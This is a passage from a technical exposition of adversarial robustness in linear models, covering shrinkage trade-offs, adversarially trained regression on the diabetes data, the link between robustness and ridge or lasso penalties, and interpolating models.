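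| Best penalty λ | 0.00025 | 0.93 |
| Standard risk at that penalty | 1.00 | 1.23 |

The adversary's usual advantage of √d over random noise in moving the prediction accounts for a factor of d = 1,000 in the squared error, and the cross term accounts for the remaining factor of about four. Random noise would need a typical length of about 32, as long as the inputs, to increase the true coefficients' error as much as the adversary does.

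If the inputs carry some information, a heavily shrunk model still has lower risk than the zero predictor under random noise, as in the ridge derivation. Only the adversary's cross term can cancel that advantage.

### The Pareto curve

A model is Pareto optimal if every model with a lower standard risk has a higher adversarial risk, and vice versa. Javanmard and colleagues find these models by minimising a weighted sum of the two risks and varying the weight. Every solution is w₀ multiplied by a factor of at most 1. In the worked example, which they plot, the Pareto curve runs from the true coefficients, with standard risk 1.00 and adversarial risk 2.05, to a factor of 0.52, with risks of 1.23 and 1.76. Factors below 0.52 raise both risks, so they are not on the curve.

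The trade-off between standard and adversarial risk worsens sharply as shrinkage increases. Shrinking from 1 to 0.8 raises the standard risk by 0.04 and lowers the adversarial risk by 0.20, about two thirds of the largest possible reduction. The last step, from 0.6 to 0.52, raises the standard risk by another 0.07 and lowers the adversarial risk by less than 0.01. An analyst who cares at all about clean inputs should therefore stop well short of the most robust model.

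The weights have a practical meaning if the adversary attacks only some of the cases. If one case in ten is under attack, the best factor is about 0.94, which raises the risk on clean cases by 0.004 and lowers it on attacked cases by 0.07.

Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024), in *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, give a simpler rule, λ = ε². They prove that this penalty keeps adversarial risk within a constant factor of the minimum for every radius. In the example, the rule gives λ = 0.25. The adversarial risk is then 1.85, about 5% above the minimum, and the standard risk is only 1.04. They call this model's extra standard risk the "free lunch" threshold, because accepting that much is enough to get near-optimal robustness. The name overstates the result, since the model still loses some accuracy and its adversarial risk is guaranteed to be near the minimum only up to a constant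 factor.

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, reaches a similar limit without assuming normally distributed inputs. For squared error in linear regression, his bound implies that the standard and adversarial risks of any model sum to at least ε²‖w‖²/3. For both risks to stay near the unavoidable σ², ε‖w‖ cannot be much larger than σ, but an accurate model needs coefficients close to w₀. So if the inputs explain most of the label's variance, a model cannot be both accurate and robust once ε is much larger than σ/‖w₀‖. The bound leaves out constant factors, so it shows when a serious conflict must arise but does not locate the best penalty.

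### Correlated inputs

Xing and colleagues prove that the best defence against a Euclidean adversary is still a ridge solution when inputs are correlated. However, the radii at which shrinkage starts and ends move further apart.

The earlier pair of inputs has correlation 0.9, and only one of them affects the label, with coefficient 1. With noise-free labels, the formulas imply that shrinkage starts at a radius of 0.35 instead of 0.80, and that the zero predictor becomes best at 1.69 instead of 1.25. Shrinkage starts early because the difference between the inputs hardly varies, so a smaller coefficient along it reduces accuracy only slightly and gives the adversary less to exploit. The sum of the inputs varies much more, so its coefficient stays useful against a stronger attack.

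Early stopping gives nearly the same protection. *Robust Linear Regression* (Scetbon and Dohmatob, 2023) analyses gradient descent started from zero, with unlimited data and errors measured against noise-free labels. For Euclidean perturbations of any radius, some stopping time gives an adversarial risk at most 1.69 times the minimum. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the best stopping time reaches the minimum, because gradient descent then passes through every shrunken copy of w₀. Running it to convergence returns w₀, which can be arbitrarily worse than the best model when the radius is large.

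### Other ways of measuring the disturbance

For an adversary with a different norm, the formula stays the same except that the dual norm of w replaces ‖w‖. Scetbon and Dohmatob prove this for every norm. The choice of norm greatly changes how large an attack a model can withstand. Suppose that k of the inputs each have a true coefficient of 1 and the rest have no effect. Rescaled to inputs of variance one, the results of Dohmatob and Scetbon put the radius at which even the best model does little better than the zero predictor at about these values:

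| Cap on the shift | Critical radius | With k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to one coordinate | 1/√k | 0.1 |
| Euclidean length | 1 | 1 |
| Total absolute change | √k | 10 |

An adversary who may change every input slightly can increase the error through each relevant one. If the total change is capped instead, the adversary must divide a fixed amount among the inputs, so spreading the signal over many of them protects the model.

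Bahmani states that the tolerable change per coordinate shrinks like 1/√d as inputs are added. This is right when the signal is spread over all the inputs. When only a few inputs carry the signal, the table's limit of 1/√k depends only on those k inputs, because perturbing an input with a coefficient of zero doesn't change the prediction.

The norm also changes the kind of penalty that works. Suppose one input has a coefficient of 1 and 400 others have coefficients of 0.02. The labels are noise-free, and the adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.1. The absolute coefficients add up to 9, so the true model has an adversarial risk of (0.1 × 9)² = 0.81. Shrinking all the coefficients by the same factor barely reduces this risk. Setting the 400 small coefficients to zero raises the standard risk from 0 to 0.16 but lowers the adversarial risk to 0.23. The small coefficients account for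 only 14% of the squared length of w₀, but for eight ninths of the sum of absolute coefficients, which determines how far the adversary can move the prediction.

Scetbon and Dohmatob show that uniform shrinkage can be arbitrarily worse than the best model. For uncorrelated inputs, they propose *soft-thresholding*, which moves each coefficient towards zero by an amount that depends on its input's variance, and sets it to zero if the move would change its sign. The lasso does the same in simple cases. Uniform shrinkage is still close to optimal when the inputs have similar variances and the true coefficients have similar sizes.

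### An adversary who shifts the whole distribution

So far the adversary has had the same budget ε for every case. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) instead limits the 2-Wasserstein distance between the original and disturbed distributions of inputs. Here, this caps the root-mean-square length of the shifts, so the adversary can change some cases a lot and others very little.

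The most damaging plan is to shift each input in proportion to the error already there. This raises the constant in the cross term from 0.80 to 1, and the adversarial risk becomes

(√R + ε‖w‖)².

The trade-off between standard and adversarial risk remains and becomes slightly worse. In the worked example, the true coefficients have an adversarial risk of 2.25. Multiplying them by the best factor, 0.42, lowers the adversarial risk to 1.87 and raises the standard risk to 1.33. The zero predictor is best once the radius reaches 0.71, compared with 0.886 for the adversary with a fixed budget per case.

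Planning for the stronger adversary adds little risk if only the weaker one appears. Scetbon and Dohmatob use this squared sum, with noise-free labels, as a convenient approximation to the ordinary adversarial risk, and prove that minimising it gives an ordinary adversarial risk within 11.3% of the minimum. In the worked example, the factor 0.42 gives an ordinary adversarial risk of 1.77, compared with a minimum of 1.76.

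Mehrabi and colleagues also find a classification problem with no trade-off. The inputs in the two classes are normally distributed around μ and −μ, with equal variance in every direction, and the adversary's perturbations are measured by Euclidean distance. A linear classifier whose coefficient vector points along μ then has both the lowest standard risk and the lowest adversarial risk. The classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of this vector. Regression predictions also depend on its length, and robustness requires a shorter vector than accuracy does. The trade-off can return in classification when the inputs are correlated or distance is measured in another norm, because different directions may then minimise the two risks.

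### The effect of sample size

In practice the model comes from a finite training set. Adversarial training fits it to inputs under their worst shift within a training radius, which may differ from the radius of the later attack. Javanmard and colleagues calculate the resulting risks as the number of cases n and the number of coefficients d grow large in a fixed ratio. Simulations with 1,000 coefficients agree closely with the calculations.

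When coefficients outnumber cases, a small or moderate training radius lowers the standard risk as well as the adversarial risk. Adversarial training shrinks the coefficients, and with so little data, this reduces variance more than it adds bias. The benefit is greatest when n is close to d, because the standard risk of least squares grows without limit as n approaches d.

With more cases than coefficients, the benefit fades. For σ² = 1 and an average squared true coefficient that makes the signal as strong as the noise, their formula gives these values near a training radius of zero:

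| Cases per coefficient | Standard risk at radius zero | Initial change per unit of radius |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | −3.19 |
| 10 | 1.11 | −0.20 |

With ten cases per coefficient, a very small radius still helps, but the standard risk rises from a radius of about 0.15 onwards. This roughly matches the ridge regression results. With ten cases per coefficient and equal signal and noise, the best ridge penalty for clean inputs is 0.1. With unlimited data, adversarial training at a radius of about 0.11 shrinks the coefficients by the same amount. A larger radius shrinks them more than the variance justifies. Protecting against an attack of radius 0.5 requires far more shrinkage than the variance justifies, so a model with this much data has to give up accuracy on clean inputs.

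As n/d grows further, the risks from adversarial training approach the Pareto curve. Training at the attack's radius leads to the most robust point, and training at smaller radii leads to points with lower standard risk. *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2020) confirms that with ample data the loss of accuracy approaches a positive limit, which rises with the radius up to the signal's full variance.

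They also find that the benefit is limited when data are scarce. If the number of inputs grows much faster than the number of cases, adversarial training with a Euclidean radius drives the training loss towards zero, but on new inputs the model does no better under attack than one that always predicts zero. The training radius alone then doesn't regularise enough, but adding a lasso penalty brings the adversarial risk back to its minimum as the data grow, provided that only a few of the true coefficients are nonzero.

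## Adversarially trained linear regression on the diabetes data

A formula gives the amount by which to shrink the true coefficients when data is unlimited, but with a real training set, adversarial training has to find the shrinkage from the data. The only number to set is the training radius ε. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) shows how ε affects a linear model and when it has the same effect as a ridge or lasso penalty.

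### The dual form

Adversarial training minimises the average squared error after each training input has received its worst shift within ε. Taken literally, this requires a search for n worst shifts at every trial value of the coefficients w. For a linear model no search is needed. As in the previous section, the worst shift enlarges each residual rᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ by ε times the dual norm of w, written ‖w‖\*, so the worst-case loss on case i is

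(|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖\*)².

Averaged over the training cases, this expands to

mean of rᵢ² + 2ε‖w‖\* × (mean of |rᵢ|) + ε²‖w‖\*².

Ribeiro and colleagues call this the dual form. It is convex in w, so standard software can minimise it directly. The last two terms act as a penalty on the coefficients, and ε sets its strength. Unlike a ridge penalty, it also depends on the residuals, so the penalty is larger for the same coefficients when the model fits badly.

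### Why one cap gives zeros and the other does not

If the adversary can change every coordinate by up to ε, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which is the lasso penalty. If ε instead limits the Euclidean length of the shift, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w, whose square is the ridge penalty.

Suppose one coefficient equals 1 and training could raise a second from 0 to 0.1. The sum of absolute coefficients would rise from 1 to 1.1, but the Euclidean length would rise only to 1.005. Under the per-coordinate cap, a weakly useful input keeps a coefficient of exactly zero because raising it would increase the penalty more than it would improve the fit. Under the Euclidean cap, the first small step away from zero barely increases the penalty, so every input with any use gets a nonzero coefficient.

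The diabetes data cover 442 patients, with ten inputs (age, sex, body mass index, average blood pressure and six blood serum measurements) and a label that measures how far the disease had progressed a year later. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, fitted the model at 200 radii and plotted each coefficient against the radius, a plot known as a regularisation path. With the per-coordinate cap, coefficients reach zero one after another as the radius grows, and the path is very similar to the lasso's. With the Euclidean cap, the path resembles that of ridge regression until the radius reaches about 0.3, where all ten coefficients drop to zero, whereas the ridge coefficients only shrink slowly as λ grows.

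### When the match is exact

The 2023 paper explains most of this resemblance. The diabetes labels are all positive and the inputs have mean zero. If the coefficients are small enough that no prediction w·xᵢ exceeds its label, every residual is positive. The mean absolute residual then equals the mean label ȳ, whatever the coefficients are, and the training objective becomes

mean of rᵢ² + 2εȳ‖w‖\* + ε²‖w‖\*².

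The penalty now depends on w alone. With the per-coordinate cap, the fit is a lasso fit, and with the Euclidean cap it is a ridge fit. Matching the slopes of the two objectives at the solution gives the corresponding penalties:

| Cap on the shift | Same fit as | Penalty λ |
|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate | Lasso | 2ε(ȳ + ε‖w‖₁) |
| Euclidean length | Ridge | ε² + εȳ/‖w‖ |

Both penalties depend on the fitted coefficients, so a radius can't be converted into a λ before fitting. The ridge formula also explains the collapse on the diabetes data. As the coefficients approach zero, ȳ/‖w‖ grows without limit, so a finite radius can correspond to an infinite ridge penalty.

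On the diabetes data, the paths stay almost identical even where some predictions exceed their labels. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this should hold approximately for any large data set whose inputs are symmetric around zero, because positive and negative residuals then balance out across the inputs. This assumes that the sign of a residual is unrelated to the input, which is less accurate under shrinkage because a shrunken model leaves part of the true pattern in its residuals.

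### The radius at which the fit is zero

Let X be the table of training inputs, with one row per case, and let ‖y‖₁ be the sum of the absolute labels. Starting from w = 0, a small step of size t in a direction v with dual norm 1 changes the training loss by about

(2t/n)(ε‖y‖₁ − v·Xᵀy).

The largest value of v·Xᵀy is ‖Xᵀy‖, measured in the norm that limits the shifts. A step away from zero therefore lowers the loss only if the radius ε is below ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁. Because the loss is convex, the zero model is the best fit whenever ε is at or above that ratio. As the number of normally distributed samples grows, the ratio approaches the critical radius from the previous section.

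A case with one input and two training cases is small enough to check by hand. Take x = (1, 2) and y = (1, 2). Then Xᵀy = 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 and ‖y‖₁ = 3, so the threshold is 5/3. For a coefficient w between 0 and 1, the residuals are 1 − w and 2 − 2w, and the worst-case loss is

½[(1 − w + εw)² + (2 − 2w + εw)²].

Its slope at w = 0 is (ε − 1) + 2(ε − 2) = 3ε − 5, which is negative when ε < 5/3 and positive when ε > 5/3.

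The threshold depends on whether the analyst subtracts the mean from the labels. With x = (−1, 1) and y = (1, 3), the threshold is 2/4 = 0.5. Subtracting the mean label gives y = (−1, 1) and a threshold of 2/2 = 1. Ridge and lasso coefficients would be the same in both versions because the inputs have mean zero. In adversarial training, leaving the mean in the labels enlarges the residuals and so increases shrinkage at any given radius.

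### The radius below which the fit is exact

When a model has more coefficients than training cases, many choices of w usually fit the data exactly. All their residuals are zero, so their worst-case loss is ε²‖w‖\*², and the best of them is the one with the smallest dual norm. This is the minimum-norm interpolating model. Ridge regression approaches the version with the smallest Euclidean norm as λ shrinks towards zero, but does not reach it at any positive λ. Adversarial training returns the minimum-norm model at every positive radius up to

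1/(n × largest |αᵢ|),

where αᵢ is the rate at which the smallest possible norm changes when the label yᵢ changes. The 2022 paper proved that such a threshold exists, and the 2023 paper gave its value, which a computer can find by solving one convex problem.

The formula comes from comparing how much the loss rises and falls when the model misses label i by a small amount t. Let N be the norm of the interpolating model. The miss adds 2εNt/n to the loss through the cross term, but it also allows the norm to fall by |αᵢ|t, which lowers the loss by 2ε²N|αᵢ|t. The exact fit remains best as long as ε|αᵢ| is at most 1/n for every case. Ridge regression has no cross term, so the same miss adds only t²/n, and at any positive λ a small enough miss lowers the penalty by more than that.

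The hand example has more cases than coefficients, but its labels happen to lie on a line, so w = 1 fits them exactly and the same reasoning applies.

| Radius ε | Fitted coefficient | Ridge penalty with the same coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.55 | 0.69 | 1.1 |
| 1.6 | 0.38 | 4.0 |
| 1.65 | 0.09 | 25 |
| 5/3 or more | 0 | Infinite |

The coefficient stays at 1 until the radius ε reaches 1.5, then falls to 0 as ε grows by a ninth. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of a more abrupt change, using a single training case with label 1 and an input of length 1. The fit is exact for any Euclidean radius below 1, and the fitted coefficients are all zero for any radius above 1.

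They found the same abrupt change in simulations with 60 cases and 200 inputs. As the radius shrank, the training error dropped suddenly to zero at the computed threshold, whereas it declined gradually for ridge and the lasso. The threshold also appeared where they expected in genetic data on wheat, and in the diabetes data after they expanded the inputs into a larger set of random nonlinear features.

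Every radius below the lower threshold gives the same model, and every radius above the upper threshold gives another, so the risk curve is flat at both ends. A search for the best radius only needs to cover the range between the thresholds and one value below the lower threshold. The next section examines whether the exact fit predicts well.

### Setting the radius without knowing the label noise

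The usual theory for the lasso recommends a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of the label noise, σ, which the analyst rarely knows. Let e be the vector of noise in the training labels. The standard guarantee requires λ to exceed 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/n, and doubling the noise doubles this value. For adversarial training with a per-coordinate cap, Ribeiro and colleagues prove a similar guarantee when

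ε > 3‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁.

Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required radius stays the same. For normally distributed noise, it is proportional to M√(log d/n), where M is the largest entry in the table of inputs. The mean squared error of the fitted values, measured against the noise-free pattern, is then at most

8ε‖w₀‖₁(‖e‖₁/n + 10ε‖w₀‖₁).

This is possible because the cross term multiplies ε by the mean absolute residual, which grows with the noise, so the effective penalty adjusts automatically. Multiplying all labels by ten multiplies the fitted coefficients by ten at the same radius. A lasso with a fixed λ would shrink the rescaled coefficients proportionally less.

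The *square-root lasso* has the same property. It minimises the square root of the mean squared residual plus λ times the sum of absolute coefficients. Both terms are in the units of the label, so the best λ does not depend on σ. Adversarial training has this property while minimising a sum of squares.

The noise vector e is unknown, but its scale doesn't affect the radius. Ribeiro and colleagues replace it with a random vector ξ of normally distributed numbers and set ε = 0.5‖Xᵀξ‖∞/‖ξ‖₁. For 442 cases and ten uncorrelated inputs of variance one, the size of the diabetes data, this gives a radius of about 0.055. The theorem's factor of 3 would give 0.33. They found that factor too conservative and chose 0.5 by experiment, so the rule still contains a tuned constant. On data from 504 lines of wheat, a model trained with this radius predicted a trait about as well as a lasso whose penalty was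 chosen by five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model and scores it on cases left out of the fit.

This rule is meant for accuracy on undisturbed inputs and doesn't account for a later attack, so it would not give the right training radius to someone who expects an attack of radius 0.2. Training with the attack's radius is not always best either, because in the same experiments a different training radius sometimes gave the lowest error under attack.

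### Earlier work on uncertain data

The link between worst-case disturbances and penalties is older than adversarial training. El Ghaoui and Lebret (*Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, 1997) assumed that the data contain unknown errors of limited total size, and minimised the largest residual length these errors could cause. They interpreted this as Tikhonov regularisation with a penalty computed from the assumed size of the errors. If only the inputs contain errors, and the square root of the errors' summed squares is at most ρ, the worst-case residual length is ‖r‖₂ + ρ‖w‖₂. Minimising this gives a ridge fit with λ = ρ‖r‖₂/(n‖w‖₂).

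Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, put a separate cap on the errors in each input. If the errors in column j of the table have length at most cⱼ, the worst-case residual length is

‖r‖₂ + Σ cⱼ|wⱼ|.

The worst errors push every column along the residual vector, so their effects add up. With equal caps on the errors, the problem is the square-root lasso, apart from the scaling of its penalty. With unequal caps, an input whose measurements are twice as unreliable gets twice the penalty. Robustness also explains why the lasso sets some coefficients to zero, since an input keeps a nonzero coefficient only if it stays relevant under every allowed error.

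Adversarial training caps the shift to each case, which is a row of the table.

| What has a cap | Worst-case objective | Exact zeros for single inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole table | ‖r‖₂ + ρ‖w‖₂ | No |
| Each column | ‖r‖₂ + Σ cⱼ\|wⱼ\| | Yes |
| Each row, by Euclidean length | mean of (\|rᵢ\| + ε‖w‖₂)² | No |
| Each row, by largest coordinate | mean of (\|rᵢ\| + ε‖w‖₁)² | Yes |

Xu and colleagues noted that earlier methods with row-wise caps had not produced sparse fits. The norm used within each row determines whether the fit is sparse, as the last row of the table shows.

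Robustness to errors in the inputs does not guarantee stability when the training set changes. Xu and colleagues also prove that methods that favour sparse fits cannot be *algorithmically stable*, meaning that a small change in the training set can substantially change the fitted model.

### Where the equivalence fails

Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, show that protecting a regression against worst-case disturbances is not always equivalent to adding a penalty. They prove that the two are equivalent when the adversary may use any disturbance of the table that, for every w, moves the vector of predictions by at most ρ times some norm of w. The worst-case loss is then the ordinary loss plus ρ times that norm. This result requires the loss to be a norm of the residuals, such as their length, rather than a squared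 length.

The row-wise caps of adversarial training do not satisfy this condition. For example, with two training cases and ε‖w‖\* = 3, residuals of 4 and 0 have the same sum of squares, 16, as residuals of 2.83 and 2.83. The attack adds 3 to the size of each residual, so the first pair gives 7² + 3² = 58 and the second gives 2 × 5.83² = 68. The coefficients have the same size for both pairs, so no penalty on coefficients alone can reproduce this difference.

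Adversarial training matches ridge regression and the lasso most closely at intermediate perturbation radii. At small radii, an adversarially trained model with more coefficients than cases fits its training data exactly, which ridge and the lasso never quite do at a positive penalty. At large radii, when perturbations are limited by their Euclidean norm, adversarial training sets every coefficient to exactly zero, which ridge doesn't do at any finite penalty.

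### Matching the penalty to the attack

The dual form suggests penalising the norm dual to the one that measures the expected attack. Ribeiro and colleagues use this form to show that an attack of radius ε raises the square root of the mean squared error on new inputs by at most ε‖w‖\*. Penalising a different norm can leave this bound large. For example, if training kept only the Euclidean length of w small and the attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε, the relevant norm is the sum of absolute coefficients, which can be √d times the Euclidean length, or about 14 times with 200 inputs.

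Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, measure how the choice of penalty affects linear classifiers. They combine adversarial training with an explicit penalty λΣ|wⱼ|ʳ, which is the lasso penalty when r = 1 and the ridge penalty when r = 2. They calculate the error rates for normally distributed inputs when the number of cases n and the number of inputs d are both very large, using the best λ for each r. Simulations with 1,000 inputs and ten random data sets agree with the calculations.

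The dual norm corresponds to r = 1 when the attacker can change every coordinate. This penalty gave the lowest error under attack when data were scarce and the attack was strong. The main comparison used an attack strength of 0.2 on a scale that grows with √d, which for 1,000 inputs of variance one is a change of only about 0.006 per input.

The best order r also depends on the strength of the attack. With as many cases as inputs, ridge (r = 2) was best when the attack was very weak, because ridge suits normally distributed data. As the attack grew stronger, the best r moved smoothly from 2 to 1, and for moderate attacks a value in between was better than either. When the attack's size was capped in a norm whose dual has order 3, the best r moved towards 3 instead. Matching the penalty fully to the attack is therefore best only when the attack is strong.

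The advantage of r = 1 comes from lower boundary error, the share of cases that the model classifies correctly until the attacker shifts them. In a run with attack strength 0.3 and a fixed λ, the fitted exponents imply that cutting the number of cases per input by a factor of 100 reduces boundary error about tenfold with r = 1 but leaves it unchanged with r = 2 or r = 3. However, r = 1 also loses more accuracy on undisturbed cases, where the model's advantage over random guessing falls about 66-fold, compared with tenfold for the other two. With very little data, the classifier trained with the matched penalty is therefore robust partly because it has learned little.

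Their theoretical bound supports the same conclusion. Under the bound, the gap between training error and test error under attack is at most ε/√n times the largest dual norm that the penalty allows, plus terms that do not depend on the attack. For a per-coordinate attack on 1,000 inputs, a limit on the Euclidean length of w allows a dual norm 32 times as large as the same limit on the sum of absolute coefficients.

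Matching also helps when some inputs are easier to attack than others. In a simulation with two blocks of inputs, the attacker could shift one block further than the other. Penalising the coefficients of the more exposed block 2.5 times as heavily gave a lower error under attack than ordinary ridge, and reversing the weights gave a higher error. The differences grew as the attack got stronger.

On real images the gain was smaller in absolute terms. Vilucchio and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with the same λ throughout. The matched penalty, r = 1, again did best under attack, but the task is easy and error rates were only around 1% or lower.

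## Models that can fit their training data exactly

When coefficients outnumber training cases, ridge regression approaches the minimum-norm model as λ falls towards zero. This model usually fits the training data exactly, even if the labels are mostly noise. On new, unperturbed inputs it often does not do extremely poorly, contrary to the view in a popular textbook quoted in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero* (Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez, 2020). Sometimes no positive penalty improves on the exact fit for these inputs, though one usually helps when inputs are attacked.

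### Zero and negative penalties

Kobak and colleagues predicted ten clinical measurements of 64 rats from the activity of genes in their livers. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the cross-validated error was clearly lowest at a positive penalty. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty they tried gave the lowest error for five of the ten measurements. For four others, a larger penalty gave the lowest error, but the error near λ = 0 was almost as low.

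They reproduced the pattern in a simulation with 64 cases, where all the inputs were weakly correlated and had the same effect on the label. With more than about 600 inputs, the best penalty was negative. At 1,000 inputs, it was −150 on their scale, or −2.3 on the scale used here.

A negative λ favours long coefficient vectors instead of penalising them. The ridge formula still gives a definite solution when λ is negative, down to a limit that depends on the training inputs. The coefficient vector is then longer than that of the minimum-norm model, and the fitted values overshoot the training labels.

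In the simulation, all the useful information lies along one direction, the sum of the inputs, which has a variance of about 101. The other 999 directions have variance 1 and no effect on the label. With only 64 cases, some combination of those 999 directions can match any set of labels, so the exact fit uses them to fit part of every label and makes the useful direction's coefficient too small. This has the same effect as a ridge penalty of about 999/64 = 15.6, which multiplies the useful coefficient by 101/(101 + 15.6) = 0.87. The inputs vary so much along the useful direction that 64 cases are enough to estimate its coefficient well, so it needs less shrinkage than this. A negative λ removes some of the shrinkage, but cancelling the whole 15.6 would be too much, because the other directions would then fit far more of the noise.

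Kobak and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. If q columns of random numbers, each with variance nλ/q, are added to any data set, the predictions of the minimum-norm fit approach those of ridge regression with penalty λ on the original columns as q grows. Low-variance inputs in real data can have the same effect as the random columns. The best explicit penalty is then the total shrinkage required minus the shrinkage the data already provide. Ullah and Welsh derive the same subtraction for noise rows.

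### When the best penalty is negative

For many real data sets with more inputs than cases, the best penalty is not negative. Wu and Xu (2020), in *On the Optimal Weighted $\ell_2$ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression*, derive the conditions that determine its sign when n and d are very large and in a fixed ratio. With more inputs than cases, the best penalty is negative if label noise is low and the true coefficients are largest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. If the true coefficients are largest where the inputs vary least, the best penalty is positive even without label noise. If the size of the coefficients is unrelated to how much the inputs vary, the rule from the ridge section holds, and the best penalty is positive whenever the labels are noisy. With fewer inputs than cases, the best penalty is never negative, provided that new data come from the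 same source as the training data.

Suppose there are two inputs per case and no label noise, a quarter of the directions have variance 5, and the rest have variance 1. Under Wu and Xu's formula, the best penalty is about −0.10 when the squared true coefficients are proportional to the variances, and about +0.11 when they are inversely proportional. Compared with λ = 0, the negative penalty reduces the standard risk by 2.6% and the positive one by 0.8%. Wu and Xu found larger gains with more inputs per case or more unequal variances.

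Label noise pushes the optimum back up, and with enough of it the best penalty is positive whatever the true coefficients look like.

They also show that a negative λ partly makes up for a penalty that weights the directions wrongly. The best weights are inversely proportional to the squared coefficient expected in each direction, as with the separate penalties for correlated inputs in the ridge section. With these weights, the best λ is never negative. An analyst rarely knows them, though, because they depend on the true coefficients.

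### Disturbances that leave the answer unchanged

These results all concern standard risk. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, ask whether an exact fit also performs well when inputs are perturbed adversarially. They study data without label noise, which removes the usual reason for a positive penalty.

Donhauser and colleagues also restrict the adversary to *consistent* shifts, which leave the true answer unchanged, as when an attacker alters an image of a cat too slightly to turn it into a dog. In the earlier linear examples, a shift could change the inputs that determine the label, so even the true coefficients made errors under attack. In a linear model with true coefficients w₀, a shift u is consistent if w₀·u = 0. The true model then has zero adversarial risk at any radius, so any adversarial risk comes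 from errors in the fitted coefficients.

Suppose the label equals the first of two inputs, so w₀ = (1, 0), and a fitted model has coefficients (0.5, 0.5). A consistent attacker can change only the second input. The model's error has two parts:

- Along the truth, the coefficient is 0.5 instead of 1, which gives a squared error of A = 0.25.
- At right angles to the truth, the coefficient is 0.5 instead of 0, which gives a squared error of C = 0.25.

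On clean inputs with variance one, the two parts count equally and the standard risk is A + C = 0.5. The attacker can exploit only the coefficient on the second input, and a shift of length ε moves the prediction by ε√C. For normally distributed inputs, the adversarial risk is

A + (1 + ε²)C + 2√(2/π)·ε√(C(A + C)).

The last term is the cross term of the earlier formula, with √C in place of the full coefficient length. Reducing C therefore lowers adversarial risk more than reducing A by the same amount does. A penalty that lowers C and raises A by the same amount leaves standard risk unchanged and lowers adversarial risk.

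### Twice as many coefficients as cases

The coefficients (0.5, 0.5) also describe the exact fit to a much larger problem. In this problem, the inputs are independent with variance one, the true coefficient vector w₀ has length 1, and there are two coefficients per training case. Without label noise, the minimum-norm model is the projection of w₀ onto the space that the training inputs span. That space has half as many dimensions as w₀, so the projection keeps half of the squared length. The projection has a component of 0.5 along w₀ and a component of length 0.5 at right angles to it.

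The component at right angles points in a different direction for every training sample, so it averages to zero over many samples. C is therefore variance. It arises even though the labels contain no noise, because different samples reveal different parts of w₀. A is the squared bias.

For ridge regression, Donhauser and colleagues give exact formulas for A and C when n and d are very large. With two coefficients per case, let

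g = [√(λ² + 6λ + 1) + 1 − λ]/4.

This is the shortfall of the fitted coefficient along w₀. Then A = g², and the standard risk is g − λg′, where g′ is the slope of g with respect to λ. C is the difference between the standard risk and A. At ε = 0.4, the formulas give these values:

| Penalty λ | Error along the truth, A | Error at right angles, C | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
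| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.766 |
| 0.1 | 0.294 | 0.212 | 0.506 | 0.749 |
| 0.2 | 0.330 | 0.188 | 0.517 | 0.746 |
| 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.143 | 0.553 | 0.756 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.104 | 0.604 | 0.780 |
| Infinite | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Standard risk is lowest at λ = 0 and adversarial risk near λ = 0.2. Just above zero, A rises at the same rate as C falls, so a small penalty barely increases risk on clean inputs but reduces the harm from the attack. The penalty that minimises adversarial risk is therefore positive for any positive attack radius.

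The benefit of the penalty is small in this example. Raising λ from 0 to 0.2 lowers the adversarial risk by 2.6% and raises the standard risk by 3.5%, so it is worthwhile only if the adversary attacks about half of the cases or more. Raising λ to only 0.1 keeps most of the benefit and is worthwhile if the adversary attacks about a quarter of the cases or more.

A larger model needs much more regularisation. With five coefficients per case, the exact fit has an adversarial risk of 1.05, which is worse than always predicting zero. The best penalty, about 8, lowers adversarial risk to 0.98 but raises standard risk from 0.80 to 0.88. Donhauser and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 cases closely match their formulas. They note that gradient descent starting from zero ends at the minimum-norm model, so early stopping should help too.

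### The same effect in classifiers

Donhauser and colleagues found that exact fits also do worse in classification, though for a different reason. They trained logistic regression adversarially on 1,000 cases with 8,000 inputs, only one of which determined the class. The attacker could change every input by up to 0.1. With so many inputs, the model can classify every training case correctly even after the attacker's worst change. Lowering the ridge penalty well below the level at which this happens substantially raised both the standard and the adversarial risk. Running gradient descent for too long without a penalty had the same effect.

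Their explanation, which they support with simulations but do not prove, concerns margins. A case's margin is how far it is on the correct side of the decision boundary after the worst shift. As λ falls to zero, training maximises the smallest margin in the training set. The model increases that margin by putting small coefficients on many irrelevant inputs, which an attacker who can change every input exploits. With a larger penalty, training comes closer to maximising the average margin, and the coefficients stay concentrated on the input that matters.

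Flipping some of the training labels gave further evidence. When enough labels were wrong that the model could no longer fit the data exactly, the adversarial risk of the unpenalised model fell. Ridge with the best λ still did better at every noise level, so wrong labels are a poor defence.

They also trained networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, after removing every image that a network had been slow to learn. Even on these unusually clean data, stopping training early gave higher robust accuracy than finishing it.

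### Noisy labels and harmless-looking fits

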